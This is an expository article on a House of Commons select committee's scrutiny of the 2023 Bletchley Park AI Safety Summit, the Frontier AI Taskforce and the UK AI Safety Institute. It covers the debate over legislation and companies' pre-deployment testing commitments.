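# Greg Clark's committee on the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

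## The committee, the summit and the government's AI testing body

Greg Clark, a Conservative MP, chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee while the British government built its first public body for testing advanced artificial intelligence. The body began in spring 2023 as a team called the Foundation Model Taskforce, which came to focus mainly on assessing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody fully knows what such models can do before they are built. The government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and on the second day it turned the team into a permanent AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025). Clark's committee had opened an inquiry into the governance of AI a year before the summit. Afterwards, it used the inquiry to ask what the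 summit had achieved, whether AI companies were giving the Institute the access they had promised, and who was accountable for the new body.

### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a government department, questions witnesses and makes recommendations. The government must respond to the recommendations but need not follow them. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, a departmental committee has up to 11 members and examines the department's spending, policies and administration. Clark's committee covered the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which included both the Taskforce and the Institute.

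The committee's main power is to send for "persons, papers and records". According to *Select committees*, by the Institute for Government, a think tank, this power does not extend to MPs, peers or ministers, and the committee has no accepted way of enforcing a summons if anyone else refuses to come. Committees therefore seldom issue one, relying instead on goodwill and on witnesses' concern for their reputations. That concern can put real pressure on witnesses. Amber Rudd, for example, resigned as Home Secretary in April 2018 after inadvertently misleading another select committee. For the AI inquiry, Clark could in principle summon the head of an AI company, but could not count on enforcing the summons, and he could not summon the Secretary of State.

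Governments undertake to reply to a committee's report within two months but often take longer. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a dated list of the inquiry's publications, dates the reply to the committee's interim report to 16 November 2023, 77 days after the report was published and two weeks after the summit. The reply to the final report took more than seven months, and an election took place in that time. Every Commons committee ceases to exist at an election, and the new committee that forms afterwards decides whether to continue its predecessor's inquiries.

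### Clark and the inquiry

Clark had run some of the policy that his committee examined. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists him as minister for universities and science in 2014–15 and Business Secretary from 2016 to 2019. He entered the Commons as a Conservative in May 2005 and sat as one throughout, apart from eight weeks as an independent in autumn 2019. He first became the committee's chair in January 2020, left in July 2022 to serve for two months as Levelling Up Secretary, and returned that October. He was the only candidate, according to *Greg Clark MP elected Chair of Science and Technology Select Committee*, which the committee published under its earlier name. Only Conservatives could stand because the House had allotted the chair to their party, but MPs of every party could vote.

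Clark was a former minister from the governing party, and he led the examination of that party's AI policy. This is common in the Commons. The Institute for Government notes that ministerial experience may give a chair useful insight, or it may make the committee less of a backbench body. When Emran Mian, the DSIT official responsible for digital technologies, gave evidence after the summit, Clark began by disclosing that Mian had worked with him at the Levelling Up department.

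The committee opened the inquiry on 20 October 2022, nine days after Clark's return. It asked how AI was affecting society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate it, and what to make of the government's proposals. According to UK Parliament, the deadline for written evidence was 25 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so the committee had set its questions before the public could use the product that would dominate the debate. By the end of the inquiry, the committee had published over 100 written submissions, heard 33 witnesses, and visited Boston, Washington and the European Union's institutions in Brussels.

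The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its first findings in an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, when 24 of those witnesses had appeared. The committee had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph and disclosed this in the second, as a sign that the technology was everywhere but was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working. At the time, the committee had six Conservative members, four Labour members and one Scottish National Party member.

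Much of the interim report concerned the AI White Paper, which the government had published in March 2023. Under it, existing regulators would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress (people can challenge a harmful decision and have it put right). A central team in government would watch for risks across the economy and for gaps between regulators. The government planned no new law at first, though ministers expected eventually to place a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles.

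The committee accepted this reliance on existing regulators as a sensible start, because new ones take years to build. But it disagreed about legislation, and wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session of Parliament due to begin that November, mainly because of timing. This would be the last session before a general election, and after the election no new law was likely until late 2025. By then the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone else had to follow. In its press notice, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee compared this danger to what had happened with GDPR, the EU's data protection law, where others found it hard to depart from an established approach. Clark said in the same notice that AI "seems certain to undergo explosive growth in its impact on our society and economy".

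No such bill came before the election. The committee did get one of its other requests, a study of whether regulators lacked any powers they needed to apply the principles. When the government set out its plans for regulation in February 2024, Clark welcomed the further detail, and the committee titled its notice *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*.

### The twelve challenges

The interim report is best known for its list of twelve challenges that the governance of AI must meet. Five of them matter for the committee's later dealings with the summit and the Institute. Bias is the risk that AI introduces or perpetuates prejudices that society finds unacceptable. Misrepresentation is the use of AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character. The open-source challenge is to choose between publishing a model's code, which may help transparency and innovation, and keeping it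 private, which may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate. International coordination is on the list because AI crosses borders, while most rules for it are national. The fifth challenge is existential risk. The committee wrote cautiously that "some people think" AI is a major threat to human life and that, if this is possible, governance must protect national security.

Witnesses and commentators disagreed about that last challenge, and the committee reported both views. It quoted an article in which Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who had just become the Taskforce's chair, warned that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. It also quoted Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, who thought that focusing on such outcomes crowded out rational discussion of any others. The committee's view in mid-2023 was closer to Pineau's.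 It described AI as "akin to other technologies", something that people instruct and whose outputs they use.

### What the committee wanted from the Taskforce and the summit

Despite that difference with Hogarth, the committee welcomed both the Taskforce and his appointment. In paragraph 108 of its interim report, it also endorsed ministers' decision to base the Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the covid-19 pandemic, calling this "agile approach" necessary and proportionate to the importance of the issue. The committee asked the government to publish the Taskforce's full membership, its terms of reference and its first pilot projects in public services. These are standard requests to make of a new public body. The committee did not ask in that paragraph about access to companies' models, although the companies had by then promised it. The government's formal reply came in mid-November,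 after the Taskforce had become the Institute.

The committee asked that the twelve challenges form the basis of the summit's discussions and that invitations go to "as wide a range of countries as possible". It also wanted a separate forum where countries with liberal, democratic values could work out how to protect one another against states and others hostile to those values. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had sounded more cautious in July. When MPs asked him whether the summit might lead to something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members include China and Russia, he replied that talking things through with "like-minded countries" was a sensible first step.

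The government invited China and also held a session for like-minded countries, which was close to what the committee had proposed on attendance. It departed from the committee's proposals on subject matter. The UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, limited the summit to risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make significantly worse, and gave biosecurity as its example. Several of the twelve challenges, such as copyright and access to data, fitted poorly within that scope. Others, especially bias, fitted only under a broad definition of safety, and Clark later pressed the summit's organisers on that point.

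### From Taskforce to Institute

The Taskforce became the government's AI testing body only later. When ministers announced its budget on 24 April 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they presented it chiefly as a way to give Britain its own capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and to spread their use through the economy. The money was to go into computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services. The plan also covered safety, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

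By 18 June, when the government named Hogarth as chair, safety had become the taskforce's priority. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and his main task over the following months would be safety research to prepare for the summit.

On 7 September, ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk from the most advanced systems. (The committee's final report mistakenly calls it the "Frontier Model Taskforce".) By then Hogarth had a seven-member advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. Yarin Gal of Oxford became the first research director.

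On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak announced in a speech at the Royal Society that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. The change took effect on 2 November with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute's founding paper. Hogarth stayed as chair, and the advisory board and research team moved to the Institute with him. The Taskforce's two older purposes, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability, remained with the department's policy staff, so the Institute worked only on safety.

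In the founding paper the department gave the Institute three functions:

- **Evaluation.** It tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The first priorities were help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the ease of breaking a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to people losing control of a system.
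- **Research.** It works on the science of AI safety, including better methods of evaluation, because testers can underestimate what a system is able to do.
- **Exchange of information.** It passes findings between governments, companies, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis.

The department said the Institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. These limits were partly technical, since a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that none exists, and the department conceded that evaluations might not find everything a system can do. They were also political, because without a new law the Institute needed companies' consent to test anything they had not yet released.

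On 8 November, Dawn Butler, a Labour member, asked Mian why a public body should test AI models when the companies already tested their own. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he replied that companies in a rush to market had commercial reasons to go easy on themselves and should not be "marking their own homework". He also said the science of evaluation was so new that it needed public money. The department had added in the founding paper that only governments hold the secret knowledge needed to test for threats to national security. Butler then asked whether the Institute was fully operational. Mian said it was up and running "in many ways", but when she pressed him, he said he would not call it fully operational.

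### The money

Mian also told Butler that the Institute had £100 million over the rest of the spending review period, meaning that financial year and the next, and that the government would "continue that funding level through to the end of the decade". The founding paper broadly matches his account, with two differences.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds". Mian left out this condition, and so did the committee when it recorded the promise in a footnote to its final report. The yearly sum is also unclear. The £100 million covered two years, so an even split would be £50 million a year, but the promise was tied to the second year's budget alone, and the department gave no figure for that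 year in the paper.

The department also claimed that the £100 million meant Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. That is hard to reconcile with the April announcement, in which ministers set aside the same £100 million for infrastructure and public procurement. Neither document shows how much of it went on safety.

### The end of the inquiry

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 23 May 2024, after a general election had been called, and published it five days later. It praised the Institute for quickly hiring researchers from universities and from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and addressed its recommendations to whoever won the election. Clark did not stand again, which he announced in a letter to his constituency chairman, as the BBC's *Greg Clark to stand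 down as Tunbridge Wells MP* reported. He stopped being chair and an MP on 30 May 2024. The government's reply, published on 10 January 2025, went to a new committee.

The main dates from the summit to the final report are these:

- **2 November 2023:** the summit closes, and DSIT publishes the Institute's founding paper.
- **8 November 2023:** the committee questions Clifford and Mian about the summit and the Institute.
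- **10 November 2023:** the committee follows up with a letter to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, who replies to Clark on 24 November.
- **13 December 2023:** Donelan gives evidence to the committee with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official.
- **17 April 2024:** Donelan, questioned in the Commons, does not confirm which models the Institute will test before release.
- **28 May 2024:** the committee publishes its final report.

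## What Clark and the committee thought the summit achieved

In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), given on 2 November as the summit closed, Clark called the summit a success that showed Britain's "convening power". He thought the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI from 28 countries and the European Union, correctly identified the potential risks. But he said existential risk was only one of the committee's twelve challenges, and many of the others needed an urgent response. He picked out bias, the faking of people's words, the identification of personal data, and whether models should be open source or proprietary. He also reminded ministers that they owed replies to the committee's interim report and to the public consultation on the AI White Paper, which had closed in June.

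Clark said much the same in the Commons a week later, with more emphasis on legislation. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), he told Donelan that it was "a considerable achievement" to get the US, the EU and China to agree a communiqué. He welcomed the promised access to frontier models and the plan to meet again in six months. He also asked her to think again about an AI Bill. The King's Speech two days earlier, which set out the government's planned laws for the coming session, had not included one. Clark repeated the committee's warning that other countries might set the rules first.

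Clark praised the diplomacy, and his criticism was mostly about domestic regulation. The organisers could have replied that this was never part of the summit's purpose. Clark had a chance to press them on it on 8 November, between the two statements.

### The four outcomes

Clifford appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that day, two days before his job as the Prime Minister's representative ended. He said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He then listed four more substantial results:

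- In the Declaration, countries agreed for the first time on what frontier AI is, what its risks are and how they might work together on them.
- Ministers from all 28 countries agreed to a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair.
- Nine leading developers agreed with a smaller group of governments to pre-deployment testing for the most extreme risks.
- South Korea would host another summit in about six months, and France a third in about a year.

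This was an organiser's account of his own event, and only the first of the four results existed yet, while the others were promises. Butler asked whether even the Declaration was binding. Clifford said it was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. He gave a similar answer about the testing agreement. He had already told Clark that the organisers had to keep the Declaration "relatively high-level" because the governments disagreed about so much elsewhere.

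Aaron Bell, a Conservative member, had doubts about the scientific report, which would contain no new research, make no recommendations and need contributions from 28 countries. He asked whether it might be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford said the same worry had led the organisers to push for a second summit after six months instead of twelve, and was one reason they chose Bengio, who felt able to finish in time. The report was loosely modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat would do the typing. Clifford thought the timing was lucky, because the industry expected the next generation of models in summer 2024 and the report would come out just before. His answer was fair for the first edition,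 but he did not explain how the report would stay current afterwards.

### China's part

Bell thought the government was right to invite China, but he asked why China had not joined the testing agreement. Some press reports had suggested a disagreement, but Clifford said there had been none. He explained that on the second day Donelan chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, where China took part and agreed to the scientific report, while Sunak chaired a separate session on security and testing for like-minded countries only. Clifford said the organisers had always planned to separate the two, because the testing was intrusive and depended on long-standing security co-operation. He added that Chinese AI companies did not at the time serve customers outside China, and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

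Bell pointed out that this could change. Clifford replied that China already controlled its own companies more tightly than any Western country did, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict models' output. He hoped that standards would converge, but thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime. China therefore agreed to the Declaration and the scientific report, but not to the testing, which was the only outcome that called for action by companies.

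In the Commons, Donelan put more emphasis on China's presence at the summit. According to Hansard, she said sceptics had predicted that China would not come, then that it would not sign, then that it would not go on collaborating, and had been wrong each time. She defended the invitation by saying that a serious conversation about AI had to include the leading AI nations. She was speaking a week after the summit, which was too early to judge whether China would go on collaborating.

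### Complaints about the guest list

Butler told Mian that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that the press had exaggerated the split between civil society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about human extinction. The department had published the list of civil society groups that attended, and he did not think they all cared about the same kind of risk.

Donelan was franker the next day, when Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked her why the government had excluded the creative industries, for whom he considered AI an existential matter. She said that not everybody could attend because the summit lasted only two days and concentrated on frontier AI, but that ministers had held roundtables with the sector beforehand. Richard Thomson of the Scottish National Party complained that the devolved governments had also been excluded, and she replied that AI was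 not a devolved matter. Her answer to Brennan is relevant to Clark's complaint because copyright was one of the committee's twelve challenges, and by her account the summit's scope had helped to keep out the people most concerned with it.

### If bias is a safety risk

Clark began the hearing by asking Clifford what the summit had meant by safety. Clifford said it covered two questions: what powerful systems can do and who should have access to them, and how far their actions match what their users intend. He said the organisers also regarded bias, discrimination and electoral interference as "dimensions of safety". When Clark asked him to confirm that unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was.

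He later gave Butler the example of a demonstration by the Institute at one of the summit's roundtables, which showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the conversation suggested that the user was working class. But he told Clark that governments still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues. He thought this was one of three large questions the summit had left open, along with whether powerful models should be open source and what should happen to countries that use AI but cannot afford to build it.

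Clark returned to the definition when he questioned Mian. Kamala Harris, then US Vice-President, had said in London on 1 November that the new US AI Safety Institute would issue technical guidance to regulators, on subjects including watermarking AI-generated content and preventing algorithmic discrimination. Clark asked whether the British Institute would do the same. Mian said it was slightly too early to say. He said the Institute might one day study whether using AI in financial decisions adds to the risk of a financial crisis, and pass its findings to regulators, but nobody yet knew how to run such a test.

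Clark argued, in effect, that Britain was behind the United States on "here-and-now" risks, his term for the harms from AI already in use, even though Donelan had said Britain could move faster because it already had an organisation in place. His reasoning was that the government accepted that bias was a safety risk, but the British safety institute had no plan to advise regulators on it, while the American one did.

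Mian replied that the two countries might divide the work differently. Another team in his department had already created a standard for public bodies to record how they use algorithms. Clark knew about the standard, but said it was voluntary, had produced only six reports in over a year, and did not appear in the White Paper. He then described a draft White House memorandum that would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. Agencies would also have to report on uses such as predicting reoffending, deciding immigration status and screening tenants.

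Clark asked whether bias in tenant screening counted as a safety issue. Mian said that safety included problems happening now. "Okay, so where are the directions to regulators?" Clark replied. Mian was not certain that regulators needed any. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, had explained how that law applied to AI, and had not waited for instructions to do so.

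The American comparison was weaker than Clark suggested. The draft memorandum covered federal agencies' own use of AI, so its closest British equivalent was the voluntary standard, not directions to regulators. The committee conceded in its final report that President Biden's executive order on AI imposed requirements only on federal bodies and relied on voluntary commitments from developers.

Clark had a stronger case about the definition of safety. Earlier in the hearing, Mian had told Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour member, that the government was using the Institute to fill a gap in safety, while regulators would handle "non-safety issues", which he described as those associated with the deployment of AI. Bias in tenant screening would be one of those issues, yet Mian treated bias as a safety matter when Clark asked about tenant screening.

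### Deepfakes and the Electoral Commission

Leaving present-day risks to existing regulators only works if they have the necessary powers. Clark asked whether the Information Commissioner's Office had them. Mian said the department had concluded that the office needed no more powers, and Clark asked to see the assessment. Mian first offered to take the request back to the department, and agreed to share the assessment only after Clark had pressed him twice more.

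The department was soon asked, in a written parliamentary question, what evidence it had for its view. Saqib Bhatti answered for the government on 29 November, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He listed guidance and other work by regulators, but cited no finished assessment. He said that the department was talking to regulators about their readiness, and that this might lead to new powers where gaps emerged.

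Clark's main example at the hearing was deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. With a general election approaching, he asked which regulator was responsible for making sure that deepfakes did not disrupt it. Mian said the Electoral Commission was responsible for electoral integrity, and Clark asked whether it had the powers it needed. Mian offered to write with details, and said there had been no widespread use of deepfakes in political information so far. Clark replied that this was a different question. He argued that a department that relies on existing regulators must make sure they have the right powers, because only Parliament can change those powers. Mian said the government would address the point in its response to the White Paper consultation.

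That response had not appeared, and the King's Speech had already gone by without a Bill. Clark thought the order was wrong, since this had been the last chance to legislate before the election. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had just gained powers through one Act, and the Competition and Markets Authority was about to gain some through another. He thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if no other regulator needed a change. Mian, by contrast, said that since Parliament was already updating the law, the government should first find out whether these updates were enough. He called the judgement "finely balanced".

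Clifford then replied more generally that, outside frontier AI, people should think of AI as changing the scale of a problem and not its kind. If somebody used Photoshop to make a damaging fake picture of Greg Clark, he said, the Electoral Commission presumably had powers to intervene. AI would make such fakes easier to produce and more common, so regulators might need more staff and skills, but that did not mean they needed new powers.

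The argument is sensible, and it may well be right about medicines, his other example. But Clifford had just said that he knew nothing about the Electoral Commission, and Mian could not provide the missing information. Clark accepted that regulators might have what they needed, but said the committee's view was that "it is worth checking that rather than assuming it".

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recorded in its final report that deepfake clips of Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, and Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, had circulated widely online. Fact-checkers had examined both by 16 November 2023, eight days after the hearing. The committee proposed requiring regulators to act against platforms that were slow to remove such clips, with fines and personal liability for senior managers.

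### The case for waiting

Donelan appeared before the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December, rather than 8 November as it had expected, and said there would be no AI Bill that session. She said every country would have to legislate eventually, but governments did not yet understand the risks well enough, and a hasty law could stifle innovation. She added that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next models were due within six months, and that testing agreements could be made faster.

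Clark asked how innovation would suffer from a one-clause Bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own five principles. Donelan said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that alone. Clark pointed out that the government had proposed exactly this in the White Paper. She replied that it had not promised to do so in that Parliament or in isolation. Her points about timing and poorly understood risks were reasonable objections to a broad law on frontier models, but she never explained what harm the single clause would do.

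Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked whether the department was checking regulators' powers for gaps, as the committee had recommended. Donelan said it had not done so "as formally as you are identifying", because any single study would soon be out of date. Sarah Munby gave the government's best evidence, saying that officials were going through the regulators systematically. She said some regulators had first thought they needed new powers but changed their minds as they learned more, and that they mostly needed guidance on applying existing law. Clark thought the covid-19 pandemic had shown the value of systematic preparation, and asked her to share the analysis. She said there might come a point when it was appropriate to share more.

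Some members disagreed with Clark. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's cross-party AI group, told Donelan that the government was right to leave a Bill out of the King's Speech. He said people kept calling for legislation but could not tell him what it should contain. In November he had quoted Randall Davis of MIT, who had told members visiting Boston that almost all the necessary regulation already existed. Katherine Fletcher, another Conservative, worried that safety rules would burden small firms. But Tracey Crouch, also a Conservative, told Mian that she found the potential harms frightening and that his answers had not given her much confidence.

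Metcalfe's objection is a good one against a general AI law, but it is weaker against the Bill in the committee's interim report. The government had itself written the Bill's minimum content, the duty on regulators.

Some summit participants had shared Clark's concerns. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and several raised interference in elections. Multiple participants also suggested that the voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". Donelan could have accepted that wording, since she and Clark disagreed about when this should happen.

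### The committee's final position

*AI Governance Update*, a summary by the law firm Bristows, says that ministers ruled out an immediate AI law in their November reply to the interim report, and that much of the reply repeated earlier statements. Clark got more in February 2024. Along with the promised study of gaps in regulators' powers, the government published its first guidance for regulators on the five principles and said it would make the algorithm standard compulsory for all departments that year. The guidance came from the department rather than the Institute. This supports Mian's point that Britain might do the same work in a different place.

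The committee noted in its final report in May 2024 that Parliament had no time left to change any regulator's powers before the election, which Clark had warned Mian about. It also asked for less than it had the previous August. The committee now wanted the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, and to report to Parliament on that every quarter.

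SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reported that the Labour government, which took office in July 2024, agreed that AI-specific legislation was required and would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Labour had called for such rules on frontier AI after the summit. They differ from the duty on regulators that Clark had asked Donelan for.

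In its final report, the committee judged that the government's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared to be accurate. It recommended that regulators concentrate on current harms and that the national security agencies lead on existential risk, with the Institute's support. If the risk grew, the committee wanted governments to discuss it at forums such as the AI safety summits. The committee gave little support for "low probability", and in the same passage it quoted the first edition of Bengio's report, which had found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes were.

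The committee commended the government for the Bletchley Park summit and hoped that its momentum would continue. It wanted later summits to set up lasting ways for countries to discuss current and longer-term safety risks and share good practice. It did not want them to lead to a global regime for governing AI, which it doubted was "either realistic or desirable". It thought countries would regulate AI differently, sometimes because of geopolitics and sometimes because of healthy economic competition.

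### The outcomes since

The Declaration remains a public statement without formal obligations, as Clifford told Butler. The scientific report has done better. Bengio's group published an interim edition on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, meeting the deadline that Bell had doubted. The first full edition followed in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report, and a second in February 2026. But Bell was right about the pace. The field was moving too fast for one report a year, so the group issued two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

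The summits also continued, but they moved away from safety. At Seoul, 16 developers made new commitments on severe risks, and 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for when a risk becomes too great. Clifford had told Bell that South Korea and France had both agreed to host on the basis that theirs would be AI safety summits. But France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider agenda. China signed the closing declaration, while Britain and the United States declined to. India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

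## Whether AI companies let the Institute test models before release

MPs could in principle check whether the companies had kept the testing agreement, but they first had to work out what the companies had promised. The agreement's public text is much vaguer than the government's descriptions of it.

### The terms of the promise

*Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of the AI Safety Summit, names ten countries, the European Union and nine developers (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately). The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that such tests should happen before and after release. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in their own countries, and eight of the nine developers were American. The statement does not commit any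 company to give the Institute a model.

Clifford described a firmer deal to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November. He said the companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing the models they planned for 2024.

He also said that governments should, at a minimum, be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. A chatbot could be tested as a chatbot, but if customers could fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers needed to try that too, and if the developer was going to publish the whole model, testers needed the whole model. The Institute was not asking "at this stage" for model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run their own copy. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for published models, since Mistral, one of the nine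 companies, specialised in open-source models.

Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the testers' questions and pass dangerous knowledge to someone else. Clifford said the Institute had "logging-free access", which meant companies would not use the government's inputs in any future version of their models.

Butler then asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford said that in the summit statement they had agreed to access consistent with testing for extreme risks, but the statement contains no such undertaking. When Butler suggested that access could be controlled, he said the agreement was not a law and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed the companies had entered into it in good faith. Three leading labs had already promised the Taskforce access that summer, but Clifford said the government was still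 negotiating the detailed agreements even with them.

Clark asked whether every developer at the summit had signed up. Clifford replied that the second day had a separate guest list of seven companies that had made voluntary commitments to the White House, plus Mistral and Elon Musk's AI company. All nine had signed, but developers that attended only the first day were not covered. Clifford hoped that anyone building models near the frontier would eventually join, but said this was now "work for other people".

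Clifford's evidence also included a good reason to check on the companies later. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, when it had no significant rival. He expected "very large" commercial pressure to release its successor early, because every month of testing would keep the product from customers.

### The attempts to check it

On 13 December, Long Bailey asked Donelan at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee whether the testing announced at the summit had begun. Donelan said it had, but only on existing models, because the next generation was not ready. This was a reasonable answer six weeks after the summit, but it meant nobody could yet say whether companies would let the Institute test new models before release, as promised.

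At the same hearing, Stringer said academics at Harvard had told him they worried that a few clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan disagreed, and cited the companies' signatures at Bletchley as proof. Clark answered with Mandy Rice-Davies's line from the Profumo affair, "they would say that, wouldn't they?" He was concerned that large companies might welcome rules that kept out smaller competitors, but the remark also applies to the testing promise, since the companies gave up very little by signing it.

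The first official claim that the Institute was testing unreleased models came on 5 February 2024. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that the Institute had "started pre-deployment testing on models from leading AI companies". He did not name the models or the companies.

Clark raised this in the Commons on 17 April, when the leading developers were about to release new models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), he asked Donelan to confirm that the Institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park". He also asked whether developers had changed their models when the Institute requested it.

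Donelan replied that the Institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the agreement. She would not say which models, which she called "highly commercially sensitive information". Clark had asked what changes the developers had made, but she said only that where testers found risks, "we expect relevant action to be taken".

Two days later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's use of "companies", unless he was counting developers outside those four or using "pre-deployment" loosely. On 20 May, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) said it had seen "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing and would share more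 in due course. That day it published results for five models, all already available to the public.

### Paragraphs 88 to 92

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed the Institute's access to models in five paragraphs of its final report. In paragraph 88, it said that Donelan had not confirmed which models the Institute would test before release, and that this was still unconfirmed when the committee finished the report. It then relayed Politico's account. In paragraph 89, it praised the Institute's work and said that the Institute, although not a regulator, had "undeniably played a decisive role" in shaping Britain's approach to regulation.

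In paragraph 90, the committee said it was "concerned by suggestions" that the Institute had been unable to access unreleased models for the testing "it was set up to undertake". If this were true, the committee said, the Institute would find it harder to do its job and to win the public's confidence in AI.

In paragraphs 91 and 92, the committee asked the government to disclose, in its response:

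- which models the Institute had tested before deployment, and the nature of the testing;
- a summary of the findings;
- whether developers had made any changes as a result;
- whether any developer had declined to make a change when asked;
- which models the Institute had been unable to get access to, and why.

The committee wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons. It said a refusal would breach the agreement reportedly reached at Bletchley Park.

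The committee was right to write "if true" and "reported", because on access it cited only a minister's refusal to answer and one news story. Clark was less guarded in the press notice, which WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reproduced. He said the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to the Institute, and called on the next government to name any who did not. This would apply to more companies than paragraph 92, because a developer might not submit a model if nobody had asked for it.

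### Can a company contravene a voluntary agreement?

The committee's word "contravention" makes sense, because a company can break a promise without breaking the law. But it would be hard to show that the promise was definite enough to break. An American developer named under paragraph 92 could have replied that the summit statement made external testing mainly a matter for its own government. It could also have said that "yet to grant access" is not a refusal, particularly if its next model was unfinished. The accusation of a broken promise would have to rest on Clifford's account, or on access agreements that the public had not seen. The government could have strengthened the accusation by publishing even an outline of those agreements.

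Naming a company would not get the Institute access to its model or delay the release. It might embarrass the company in front of customers, and Clifford had told Butler that the developers made their money largely by selling to businesses and followed those customers' incentives. But the Institute would need the same company's goodwill to test its next model. The better argument for naming is that MPs could hardly judge whether voluntary commitments were enough without knowing which companies had kept them.

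The government had good reasons for confidentiality. News of an unreleased model is valuable to competitors, and details of a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Mian had told Butler in November that there was a "fine balance" between protecting sensitive tests and publishing enough to create confidence in them. But these reasons apply mostly to detailed findings and to models still in development, and are much weaker for a list, published after release, of the models the Institute had tested beforehand. Donelan could fairly refuse to give Clark names in April, but she could still have told him whether all the companies were complying.

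The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches data and AI, thought the voluntary arrangement was inadequate even where companies co-operated. Its paper *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, noted that testers usually sent prompts to a model through a programming interface and could not inspect its training data. A developer could alter a model after the test, so the results were little guide to the product the public used. Testers could not stop a release, whatever they found. The paper compared this to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

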